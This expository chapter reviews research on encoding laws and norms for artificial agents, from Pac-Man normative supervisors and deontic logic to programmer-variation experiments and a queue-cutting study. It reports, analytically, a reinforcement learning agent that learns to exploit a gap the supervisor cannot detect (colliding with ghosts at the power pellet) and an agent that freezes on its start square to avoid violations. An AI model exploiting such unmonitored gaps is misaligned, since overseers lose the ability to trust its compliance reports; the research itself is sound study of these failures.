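Bench-Capon and Modgil worked through their traffic example on paper. Other researchers have built programs that follow written rules and run them through thousands of games, mostly in versions of Pac-Man. A maze is much simpler than a road, but it lets researchers count how often an agent breaks a rule and find out why.

### A supervisor that removes forbidden moves

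In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, which kill on contact. Eating one of the few larger "power pellets" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and the player can then eat them for extra points. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) used a maze with 97 ordinary pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that choose a direction at random at each junction. The player scores 10 points for each pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point for each move.

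The player was a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error what moves raise its score. After 250 practice games, it won 90.9% of 1,000 test games and ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game. Neufeld then imposed the "vegan" rule, which forbids eating ghosts and which Noothigattu and colleagues had used in an earlier study.

The agent itself did not learn this rule. A separate program called the normative supervisor enforced it by carrying out four steps before each move:

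1. It lists the current facts, such as where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether the ghosts are scared.
2. It combines these facts with the rules, which Neufeld wrote in defeasible deontic logic. This is a logic of obligations and permissions in which rules hold by default and give way to exceptions or stronger rules.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid.
4. The supervisor passes the remaining moves to the agent, which picks the one it expects to score best.

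If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor allows the moves that break the fewest rules. The design is therefore a form of regimentation with a fallback.

With the supervisor running, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts per 1,000 games, down from about 1,740, and still won 90.7% of its games. Neufeld checked the records of the violations and found that Pac-Man had no permitted move in any of them, nearly always because it was stuck between two scared ghosts. Neufeld also proved that Pac-Man can run out of permitted moves in this maze only when it is caught between two ghosts or cornered by one in a dead end.

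The ghosts move at random, so the agent must have encountered many positions that Neufeld never considered individually. These are still grade-one tests, since each position is a new combination of facts that the rules already cover.

The supervisor checks only the next move, so it cannot steer the agent away from problems further ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road it may not enter. The supervisor would stop the car at the entrance and make it turn back, although a planner that accounted for the rule would have chosen another route. If the road leading there were one-way, the car would have to trespass or reverse illegally.

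### What counts as eating a person

A program cannot apply a rule against eating ghosts if it works only with coordinates and five actions (four directions and "stop"). Neufeld therefore wrote further rules to define what counts as what. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. Philosophers call such rules constitutive norms, and they call rules that oblige, forbid or permit something regulative norms.

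Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used constitutive norms to connect a very general duty to the same Pac-Man moves. The "benevolent" rule set has only one duty, to be benevolent at all times. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the theorem prover can infer that Pac-Man must not move onto a scared blue ghost. The resulting behaviour is the same as under the vegan rule.

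This structure helps when the world changes. When Neufeld moved the agent to a maze that also had an orange ghost, the duty of benevolence stayed the same. Adding one rule, that eating the orange ghost counts as eating a person, was enough to protect the ghost. A legislator could similarly extend a whole body of traffic law to electric scooters by adding them to the definition of a vehicle.

However, somebody still has to write the extra rule. If a green ghost appeared and no rule mentioned it, the prover could not conclude that eating it was not benevolent. This is a grade-three case, and the general duty does not help with it.

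Another of Neufeld's games shows the same limitation. A merchant travels through a forest collecting wood and ore, and has a duty to be environmentally friendly. Under the rules, extracting wood from trees and picking it up both count as deforestation, which is not environmentally friendly, although a merchant with no wood may take some. Everything else the merchant does counts as friendly by default, so if the game allowed the merchant to set fire to the forest, doing so would comply with the rules.

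"Be benevolent" and "be environmentally friendly" sound like the purposes that Fuller wanted judges to consider. A judge could use such a purpose to decide a new case, but the prover can only apply the definitions it has.

### Training an agent on its rules

The supervisor worked less well in a smaller maze of 5 × 3 squares, with 11 ordinary pellets, one power pellet and one ghost. Pac-Man ate no ghosts under supervision, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. The agent had learned to play with eating the ghost as an option, which the supervisor removed.

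Neufeld tried two ways of bringing the rules into training. In the first, the supervisor removed forbidden moves during practice games too. In the second, the agent could try forbidden moves but was penalised whenever the supervisor detected a violation. The table shows the results of 1,000 test games for each version, after 9,000 practice games. Some versions used the vegan rule and others the benevolent rules, which forbid the same moves.

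| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Without the rules | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Forbidden moves removed | No | 54.8% | 223 | 478 |
| Forbidden moves removed | Yes | 80.5% | 417 | 138 |
| Violations penalised | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Violations penalised | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

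An agent trained under a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves still ate 478 ghosts when Neufeld switched the supervisor off. The agent had never tried those moves, so its estimate of their value was still the initial zero. A forbidden move therefore looked best whenever the agent expected every permitted move to lose points. A self-driving car prevented from breaking rules for months could likewise have no information about why it should avoid breaking them.

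Penalising violations worked better, especially when combined with the supervisor. In one version of this method, the agent estimates future violations and future points separately. It first selects the moves with the fewest expected violations, giving more weight to violations that come sooner, and uses points only to choose between these moves. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty then makes no difference to which strategies count as compliant, so the designer doesn't have to invent a number such as the penalty of 10 in the earthquake relief program.

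Giving compliance absolute priority can also stop an agent from acting. In the larger maze, the Pac-Man agent with this priority stayed on its starting square, where it could not break a rule. A version that used a weighted sum of violations and points did play, eating 34 ghosts per 1,000 games without the supervisor and 21 with it. The agent trained without the rules ate 43 under supervision, probably because it had not learned to avoid getting trapped between ghosts.

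Changing the rules may not change a learning agent's behaviour, as Neufeld also found in the larger maze. The agent could not store a value for every possible position, so it estimated values from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet and the number of scared ghosts one step away. After Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts and retrained the agent, it still avoided both colours, eating only 18 blue and 17 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.

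The written rules distinguished blue ghosts from orange ones, but the agent's features did not record colour. After Neufeld added colour to the features, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An agent can therefore have a grade-three gap even if its rules mention the missing fact, because the part of the program that learns may have no variable for it.

### The gap at the power pellet

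The Pac-Man experiments also include a case that Neufeld's rules missed. In an early run of 100 games, Neufeld used "vegetarian" rules, which allow Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, and the supervisor recorded no violation.

Pac-Man and the ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The game makes ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man reaches a power pellet, before it determines who eats whom. The supervisor checked the move before the ghost became scared, so the rules did not count moving towards it as eating it.

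This is grade-three novelty, because the rules could not describe a ghost that was about to become scared. It came from a quirk in the code of an existing Pac-Man implementation that Neufeld had used, and nobody had designed it as a test. Tests of this kind are more likely when different people write the rules and build the agent's world.

The rules as written allowed the move, and the program detected no problem. A person who knew how the game worked and had been told not to eat blue ghosts would probably have waited for the ghost to pass. The supervisor's violation reports help investigate known kinds of failure, but they cannot reveal this one because the supervisor generates a report only when a move breaks a rule.

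After Neufeld increased the agent's training from 100 to 250 games, the problem did not occur in 1,000 test games, because the better agent didn't get into that position. Neufeld concludes that testing a poorly trained agent can be useful, since it may get into situations that a skilled one avoids.

In the small maze, however, better training made the problem worse. An agent trained with forbidden moves removed could no longer earn 200 points by eating a ghost in the ordinary way, but it could still earn them by colliding with a ghost at the power pellet, and it learned to do this deliberately. This is why the table shows that it ate 138 ghosts with the supervisor running and no violations reported.

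Neufeld closed the gap with a rule that kept Pac-Man away from the power pellet. After training with this rule, the supervised agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games. But when Neufeld imposed a similar rule in the larger maze on an agent that had trained without it, the win rate fell to 13.9%. That agent had learned to move towards the power pellets, and when the supervisor blocked those moves, the agent's next-best option was sometimes to stand still until a ghost caught it.

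How often unforeseen cases arise therefore depends partly on the agent. An agent that does not learn will meet a gap like this one only by chance, but one that learns may come to use the gap regularly if it gains something by doing so.

### What to do after breaking a rule

Contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a driver's duty to return to the left after crossing a solid line, matter in unforeseen situations because an agent may be forced to break a rule, as Pac-Man is when trapped between two ghosts. It then needs to know which remaining option is least bad.

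Obligations that have exceptions, or that apply only when another obligation is violated, are surprisingly difficult to express in logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known example about cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea may have a fence.

In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, anything that follows from what is obligatory is also obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence. But the rules forbid fences, so the logic produces a contradiction.

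A programmer could avoid this by treating white fences as an exception to the ban, but that would change the law. An inland owner with a white fence has broken the ban and then done the next best thing, whereas an exception would mean that the owner had done nothing wrong. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner there has broken no rule and can paint the fence any colour.

Neufeld tested a contrary-to-duty obligation by requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it was going to eat a ghost. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was immediately east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. Under the vegan rule alone, moving east, moving west and stopping each counted as one violation, so the supervisor allowed all three. With the additional rule, moving in either direction broke two rules and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor allowed only stopping.

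Counting violations can also produce an answer to a grade-two conflict, but it treats every rule as equally serious. A car that had to break either two minor parking rules or one rule against hitting pedestrians would hit a pedestrian. The result also depends on how the rules are drafted, since splitting one prohibition into two overlapping ones doubles its weight.

A designer can use this deliberately. Neufeld added a second rule against eating the blue ghost to give more weight to sparing it. In the larger maze, the number of blue ghosts Pac-Man ate per 1,000 games then fell from 23 to 2, while the number of orange ghosts he ate rose from 20 to 34. The method works if the designer has thought about which rule should prevail, but then the conflict is no longer grade two.

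Penalties during training did not teach the agent to follow contrary-to-duty obligations. In a "pacifist" version of the merchant game, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and must hand over its goods if bandits attack. The only path through the forest crosses a dangerous area. The supervisor made the merchant surrender its goods there, but a merchant trained with penalties fought the bandits. Both responses incurred the same penalty because the merchant was already in violation, and fighting let it keep its goods.

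Neufeld fixed this by also recording how many rules each action broke. The merchant then surrendered, because fighting broke an additional rule. On a map where avoiding one dangerous area meant passing through two others later, the merchant deliberately entered the first to commit fewer violations overall, a justification few courts would accept.

All these contrary-to-duty tests are grade one, because Neufeld wrote both the original duty and the rule about what to do after breaking it, and designed the merchant's maps so that the rules would apply.

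### Priorities in answer-set programming

Hatschka and colleagues built an alternative supervisor using answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. Each obligation has a level of importance. The solver looks for the set with the least serious violations at the highest level, and considers lower levels only to break ties.

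Suppose a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues put the promise at level 2 and the duty to help the child at level 3, so the solver selects going to the hospital. Obligations at the same level can also have weights, so that several smaller duties together can outweigh a larger one.

This approach gives the right results for the cottage example, including the difference between an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation. But Hatschka and colleagues had to specify that the rule about white fences does not apply by the sea. The seaside exception originally applied to the ban on fences, and someone had to notice that it also affected the rule about white fences. A large body of law has many such connections, and an agent's designers could miss some of them.

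Hatschka and colleagues then tested their supervisor in Neufeld's Pac-Man framework, using 1,000 games for each rule set. Under the vegan rule, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts, compared with 43 under Neufeld's supervisor, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new supervisor was faster, averaging 6.7 seconds compared with 10.1.

For the vegetarian rules, they report 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game, compared with 0.01 for Neufeld's version. This comparison is misleading, because Neufeld's figure matches an early run of 100 games in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost at the power pellet. In Neufeld's later run of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate none. The two supervisors therefore seem about equally good at preventing violations.

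Hatschka and colleagues also wrote a more complicated rule set. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. They ranked protecting the blue ghost above the other two duties. Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, which fits that ranking. This was again a grade-one test, because they had identified the possible conflicts and set the priorities beforehand.

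They knew about the power-pellet problem, which also affects their version. Their rules forbid Pac-Man from moving towards ghosts that are already scared, so the rules do not cover a ghost that becomes scared after he has moved.

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with duties to maintain a condition. Someone who has to keep a child dry must do more than avoid pouring water on the child. If rain is coming, they may need to keep the child indoors. A list of forbidden actions is a poor substitute for that duty, because many events could make the child wet.

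### Suspending the least important rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, describe an agent that plans several steps ahead and can temporarily suspend a rule. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares a home with a person. Its four rules have the following weights:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
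| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

A simpler planner might look for the course of action most likely to satisfy every rule. But when rules conflict, the probability of satisfying all of them is zero whatever the robot does, so this planner has no basis for choosing. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot decide at each step whether to keep or suspend each rule. Suspending a rule incurs a cost equal to its weight, and costs further in the future count for less. For a single rule, the total is

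cost = Σ γᵗ w

where w is the rule's weight, t is the number of steps from now, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum covers only the steps at which the rule is suspended. The robot adds up the costs for all its rules and looks for the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose a person talking on the phone is about to walk into a room with something harmful on the floor. The robot can warn them only by interrupting. Warning them immediately carries a penalty of 5, because the robot suspends the rule against interrupting for one step. If it stays silent and the person gets hurt at the next step, it must suspend the rule against injury. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, that penalty is at least 0.9 × 40,000 = 36,000, so the robot gives the warning.

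The method also favours a short interruption, because the penalty grows with each step the robot talks. Three steps would bring a total penalty of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. One step is enough to warn the person, so the robot stops talking after that step. The rule was only suspended, so the robot resumes following it from where it left off, as if the interruption had not happened. This suits an emergency better than deleting the rule or treating it as permanently broken.

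Like the penalties in older designs, the weights rank even pairs of rules that the designer never compared, so the ranking can be arbitrary. Under these weights, one step of injury to a person counts as much as 200 steps of damage to the robot. Domain experts, like those who interpreted Bhuiyan's overtaking scenarios in Queensland, might question that ratio, but the program cannot check it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz implemented their method in a simulated vacuum-cleaning environment as a proof of concept. They chose the rules, the weights and the kinds of mess the robot could encounter, so conflicts between these rules are grade-one tests. The planner also requires a model of each action's possible results and the facts that hold in each state. As with the wet tar, a higher weight on preventing injury would not help if that model did not classify the hazard as harmful.

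Kasenberg and Scheutz also want robots to be able to learn new rules, possibly from a single instruction in ordinary language. For instance, a person could tell the robot not to vacuum while the baby is asleep, so the designer would not have to anticipate that rule. The robot would still need a way to detect whether the baby was asleep, and a weight for the new rule relative to keeping the rooms clean.

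## Experiments with people who turn law into code

In most of these simulations, the same researchers wrote the rules and decided how the program would apply them, so the results cannot show whether another designer would have written the same program from the same law. If designers differ, an agent's behaviour in an unforeseen case depends partly on who built it. To test whether they differ, researchers have given several people the same legal text and compared their programs.

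### One drive, 52 programs

In 2013, Lisa Shay and three colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. The researchers gave them the speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer had recorded during an hour-long commute, along with realistic speed limits for the route. Each programmer worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

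Shay and colleagues divided the programmers into three groups and told one to implement "the letter of the law". Accounts of the other groups differ. In the passage that Ars Technica quotes, the second group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and the third received the same specification and a spoken briefing on it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between the letter of the law and its intent, where following the intent meant tolerating minor infractions.

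*Strict-ish liability?*, from Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets for this drive ranged from none to as many as there were speed readings above the limit. The programmers had exact figures for the speed and the limit, so measurement error cannot explain the difference.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A sensor records a car's speed once a second on a road with a 65 mph limit. The readings are 63, 66, 67, 66, 64, 66, 72, 73, 71, 66, 64 and 63 mph.

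| What the program treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 8 |
| Every reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 3 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| Every run above the limit, ignoring dips of a second or two | 1 |
| Every reading more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

A programmer could defend any of these methods. A speed limit sets how fast a driver may go, but does not define how long one offence lasts or when the next begins. Police officers with speed guns rarely need to know, because they usually take one reading and write one ticket. It matters only when a sensor measures speed continuously. Even a rule as precise as a speed limit therefore has some open texture, and the new fact that exposes it is a continuous recording of an ordinary drive.

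The programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer was a more serious offence, and whether to allow any tolerance. On some hills in the recorded drive, the car exceeded the speed limit even though the driver had set the cruise control to that speed. A program without any tolerance would fine a driver for that.

Some of the students, particularly those who had implemented the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph above the limit, according to Ars Technica. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she said yes only if she could write in a secret exemption for herself. The students evidently had some idea of what sensible enforcement looked like but had not put it into their programs.

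In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), the same four researchers point out that the designers of an enforcement program must make every decision about context in advance. For example, red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which somebody had to choose. The program then applies that choice identically every time. This makes the choice hard to notice, because someone who runs only one program won't see that another programmer would have chosen differently.

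### When the clock changes the decision

The question of how long an offence lasts also affects agents that act. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot incurs a penalty for each time step at which it suspends a rule, so the total penalty depends on how many steps the designer puts into a second.

Suppose a car that uses their method finds a traffic cone in its lane. It can pass the cone by driving on the wrong side of a solid line for four seconds, or it can hit the cone. The designer has given the rule against crossing the line a weight of 5 and the rule against hitting objects a weight of 100. The collision lasts one step.

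If the car makes one decision a second, the penalty for crossing the line is 4 × 5 = 20, ignoring the discount for later steps. That is less than 100, so the car goes round the cone. If an engineer upgrades the car to make ten decisions a second without changing the law or the weights, the penalty for the same manoeuvre is 40 × 5 = 200, and the car hits the cone.

A designer can prevent this by penalising each second instead of each step, but has to notice the problem first. A designer who tested the car only at one decision a second would have no reason to think the step length mattered legally.

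### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

The speed-limit experiment measured how much the programs differed, but it did not easily show which were wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a statute for which part of the answer was beyond dispute. They recruited 19 computer scientists, who were students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and six law students. The 15 teams consisted of five computer scientists working alone, four pairs of computer scientists, and six pairs of a computer scientist and a law student.

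Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users about their debts and predicted whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from certain kinds of fraud or theft, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would impose "undue hardship".

Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan should get an answer about each. Escher and colleagues tested all 15 tools on hypothetical debtors with different debts, and only 2 gave correct and complete advice.

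Several teams of computer scientists thought that debts from fraud would be forgiven if the debtor took out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying." Fuller thought that this kind of absurd result should make a reader go back to the purpose of the law, but the team followed its reading of the text anyway.

Other tools stopped asking questions too soon. For instance, some did not ask about student loans if a user reported owing child support. Three kinds of debt give eight possible combinations, including no debt of any kind. A tool that stops at the first "yes" gives complete advice for only the four in which the user has at most one kind of debt.

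These are failures on grade-one novelty, since the designers knew about every kind of debt and overlooked only the combinations. The simulated car with the siren could not fail in this way, because its tables had an entry for every combination of line and emergency. Writing a sequence of questions by hand does not guarantee that every combination is covered.

### Five treatments of "undue hardship"

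Judges have to interpret "undue hardship", and American courts use two tests. Most federal appeal circuits follow the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances, according to Escher and colleagues.

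The teams dealt with the phrase in five ways:

| What the tool did | Teams without a law student | Teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Omitted the phrase and treated all student debt as impossible to cancel | 1 | 0 |
| Made the judges' tests stricter and more concrete | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

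Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 teams, 26 (about 25%) treated the phrase in the same way. The actual agreement was lower, because teams in the same row differed in detail. Of the five teams that made the tests stricter, three used only the Brunner standard and two mixed it with the more lenient one, which no court does.

None of the nine teams without a law student recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. Three came across the Brunner standard while searching online, and some participants highlighted it with the cursor, but none of the three used it. They thought repeating the statute's own words was the faithful approach.

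The law students all saw the ambiguity, but most believed a computer needed clear categories. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. One team's tool asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more generous, allowing for small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

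A designer who defines "emergency" as an engine fault likewise excludes every other kind of emergency without having considered it.

Six teams had their programs ask users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship, instead of choosing a definition. This does not help users much, but it leaves the decision with a person, which a self-driving car approaching a junction usually cannot do.

### Confidence in the tools

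After the task, 16 of the 19 computer scientists said they would put their tool on a website that gave legal advice to the public. Fifteen would let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted the advice website, but none would let the tool decide a case.

The computer scientists were more confident than the West Point students, who were reluctant to drive under their own programs. One possible reason is that the students had to imagine being ticketed themselves, while the bankruptcy tools would mostly affect other people. Another may be that the students could see the tickets from a whole drive, and most people have a sense of how many speeding tickets are reasonable for an hour's commute, whereas few programmers have a similar sense of bankruptcy law.

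Both results bear on whether designers would notice a gap. Most of the bankruptcy tools contained serious errors even though their builders had just finished testing them. When computer scientists worried about mistakes, they thought of software bugs, which they expected further testing to remove, but a tool that runs as its programmer intended can still misstate the law.

### Specifications, lawyers and shared tests

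Shay and colleagues recommended a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and wanted the code to be open to inspection. They also thought that careful specifications and rigorous testing would reduce the variation between programs. This is plausible, since a specification that said "one ticket for each unbroken run above the limit" would leave programmers little room to differ on that point. However, the range from no tickets to one per reading covers all 52 programs, so it does not show how much the written specification helped.

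A specification also moves the decision to whoever writes it. Shay and colleagues warned against outsourcing the writing of the specification, because seemingly minor details can change the outcome so much that someone with authority to make rules should settle them.

The bankruptcy experiment shows how a specification can go wrong. Five of the six law students wrote outlines or drew flowcharts for their computer scientist partners, and many of these were vague about what the tool should do next. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. The computer scientists treated these documents as authoritative. When one law student pointed out that the tool had jumped to the wrong question, the student's partner replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team changed nothing.

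A programming language that follows the structure of the law could prevent some of these mistakes. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, which represents the French tax code section by section and clause by clause. A similar language for bankruptcy law would make programmers more likely to keep the three kinds of debt separate, as they are in the statute, but programmers would still have to work out what "undue hardship" meant.

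Adding a law student did little to improve the finished tools. One of the six teams with a law student got the structure right, compared with one of the nine without. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results don't support the idea that having a lawyer on the team is enough.

All six teams with a law student recognised the ambiguity, and none of the other nine did. If having a law student made no difference, the chance that the six teams that recognised it would be exactly those six is 1 in 5,005. So lawyers can help a team see that the law leaves a question open, even if the team then answers it badly.

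The two successful teams also talked more about what they did not understand. In one, a computer scientist challenged a partner's reading of the statute and found a consumer law organisation's explanation that resolved the disagreement. In the other, the law student asked how the program worked and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. This second team's tool combined a separate answer for each debt, so it covered every combination of debts. Two teams are too few to show that this kind of discussion caused the success, but it is reasonable to try.

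Shared test cases have better support, although neither experiment compared teams that had them with teams that did not. The teams tested their own tools and missed errors that Escher and colleagues found by trying debtors with several debts. A list of the eight combinations, with the correct advice for each, would have exposed these errors. It would also have given the law students an easy way to contribute, since in half of the mixed teams they took no part in testing.

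Designers of driving software could write shared scenarios and have outside experts interpret them, as Bhuiyan did for Queensland's overtaking rules. Agreeing on the correct number of tickets for the West Point drive, such as two, would have revealed most of the differences in how the programs counted. But shared tests work best where the answer is already settled, and whether a given debtor faces "undue hardship" may depend on the court.

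### Scoring a language model's draft

Variation between human designers also complicates the use of language models to draft legal code. Janatian and colleagues tested GPT-4 by comparing its decision paths with paths that people had made. If two competent people would have encoded an article differently, a draft can differ from one person's version without being wrong, or it may match that version but repeat a choice the person made without noticing.

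Running hypothetical cases through the drafts, as Escher and colleagues did with their teams' tools, would be more informative. Researchers could also have a model encode the same statute many times and count how often the drafts gave different results for the same case. Each difference would point to a question that the statute may leave open, which a legislator or regulator could answer before any car relied on it.

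If many manufacturers used the same model, their cars might well behave more alike than cars with separately written rules. But they would share any mistaken assumption in the model's draft, so comparing the manufacturers' code would no longer reveal it.

### From students to carmakers

Most participants in both experiments were students, and the bankruptcy teams had only an afternoon. Escher and colleagues think their set-up resembles legal hackathons and small non-profit projects, and caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A carmaker could afford specialist lawyers and years of testing, and would probably avoid mistakes such as overlooking that a person can have two debts at once.

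However, even experienced people may still have to make choices. Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session on the speed-limit experiment, gave the example of TurboTax, a widely used American tax program. He said it contains many judgements about the law, which the tax authority accepts largely without question.

The tasks also differ from driving because the students' programs judged a drive after it was over or advised people about their debts, and a person could still review the result. An agent that acts has less time to decide, but it can sometimes avoid the disputed question. A car that never exceeds 65 mph would get no tickets under any of the five counting methods, so its designer does not need to know which is right.

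Using the strictest reading of a rule works when one reading is stricter than the others and obeying it has few drawbacks, but not when it conflicts with another rule. A car that must cross a solid line to let an ambulance past cannot satisfy the strictest reading of both duties, so its designer has to decide how far and for how long the car may cross, and how close the ambulance must be first.

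## Experiments on when people think a rule may be broken

A human driver who hears a siren beside a solid line has to answer the same questions as the designer of that car, but on the spot. Researchers have studied this ability mostly with rules simpler than traffic law. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule against cutting in line, which everyone can state and most people agree has exceptions.

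### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

In 2020 the researchers recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario somebody had a different reason for wanting to go to the front, and the participant said whether that was acceptable.

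The reasons differed in how long the person would delay the line, how much that person would gain, whether the people waiting would gain too, and how often the situation arises. Awad and colleagues also recorded whether the person had already waited once and whether they wanted the main service, such as buying food at the deli. Wanting the main service roughly indicates whether the purpose of the queue is at stake, since a customer who needs a clean spoon isn't competing for sandwiches.

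| Queue | Reason for cutting in | Wants the main service | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deli | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli | Dropped a spoon and needs another | No | 85% |
| Deli | Wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli | Has fasted for 24 hours and is extremely hungry | Yes | 31% |
| Deli | Has questions about a catering order for next week | No | 31% |
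| Deli | Wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Bathroom | Needs to throw up immediately | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | Has a friend at the front | Yes | 27% |
| Airport | Has a flight in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport | Has a flight in three hours | Yes | 19% |

These percentages combine two groups whose answers the paper lists separately. The published figures imply 400 respondents, so they probably include people who failed the attention check.

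No short rule reproduces the answers. "You may cut in unless you want the main service" would allow the catering customer to cut in but not the diabetic. The length of the delay does not explain the answers either. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) note in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, an earlier version of the study, that a customer buying a soda might hold up the line no longer than one asking for tap water.

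Participants also disagreed with one another, with an average of about 28% giving the less popular answer across the 25 scenarios. An agent that is supposed to do what people would do has a clear answer to match in the spoon case but hardly any in the tap water case.

To find out what lay behind the judgements, Awad and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −50 to +50, how much cutting in would help or harm the cutter, the line as a whole, and the first, middle and last people in it. Participants also rated what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. This question tests for universalization, which means judging an act by imagining that everybody felt free to do it. The researchers treat it as a stand-in for whether everyone would agree to the exception.

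Universalization correlated with the judgements most strongly of all the ratings. Awad and colleagues conclude that people start from the rule but also use its consequences and what others would agree to when they decide whether to override it. The evidence fits that account but doesn't prove it, because the same people supplied the ratings and the judgements. Someone who had already decided that the diabetic may go first could, for that reason, rate the harm to the others in line as small. Half the participants gave their ratings before judging and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, but this doesn't rule out that their judgements influenced their ratings.

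### From answers to a preference network

Awad and colleagues then modelled the judgements in a form a machine could use. They extended CP-nets, diagrams that show which preferences depend on which facts, into SEP-nets, short for scenario, evaluation and preference. Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting in. Evaluation variables hold a person's estimates of the consequences. The preference variable is the verdict, "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

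Suppose a participant reads about the dropped spoon and rates the effect on the whole line as −5. One version of the network puts this rating in a band from −20 to 0. If most other participants whose ratings fell in that band accepted the spoon request, the rating counts as a vote for "acceptable". The participant's ratings for universalization, for how likely the scenario is, and for the first, middle and last people in line each produce a vote in the same way. If four of the six votes are for "acceptable", the network predicts that this participant will allow the request. In a tie, it gives the more common answer for that location.

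This version predicted 78.7% of the judgements correctly, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. The network's advantage is that an engineer can see which ratings produced a verdict. But much of its accuracy comes from being given the reason. Judging by the published percentages, a program that ignored the ratings and always gave the most common answer for each of the 25 reasons would be right about 72% of the time.

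The designers still made many of the same choices as the designer of a hand-specified agent. They picked the locations, reasons, rating questions, bands and voting method. They also decided what counted as the main service, and they concede that people could see the deli's main service as getting anything at all from the cashier.

The network also depends on its list of reasons more than people do. It looks up votes separately for each reason, so it has no votes for a twenty-sixth reason, such as a customer wanting to report a gas leak. The accuracy test could not detect this gap because every reason in the test also had to appear in the training data. In effect, the test measured how well the network predicted further answers about familiar reasons, which involves at most grade-one novelty.

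A designer could remove the reason from the lookup and rely on the ratings alone, which might well carry over to new reasons. The participants in the experiment produced the ratings themselves by working out who would lose how much if somebody asked for a spoon. A machine would need its own way to predict those effects, and the car that pulled into wet tar failed at that step.

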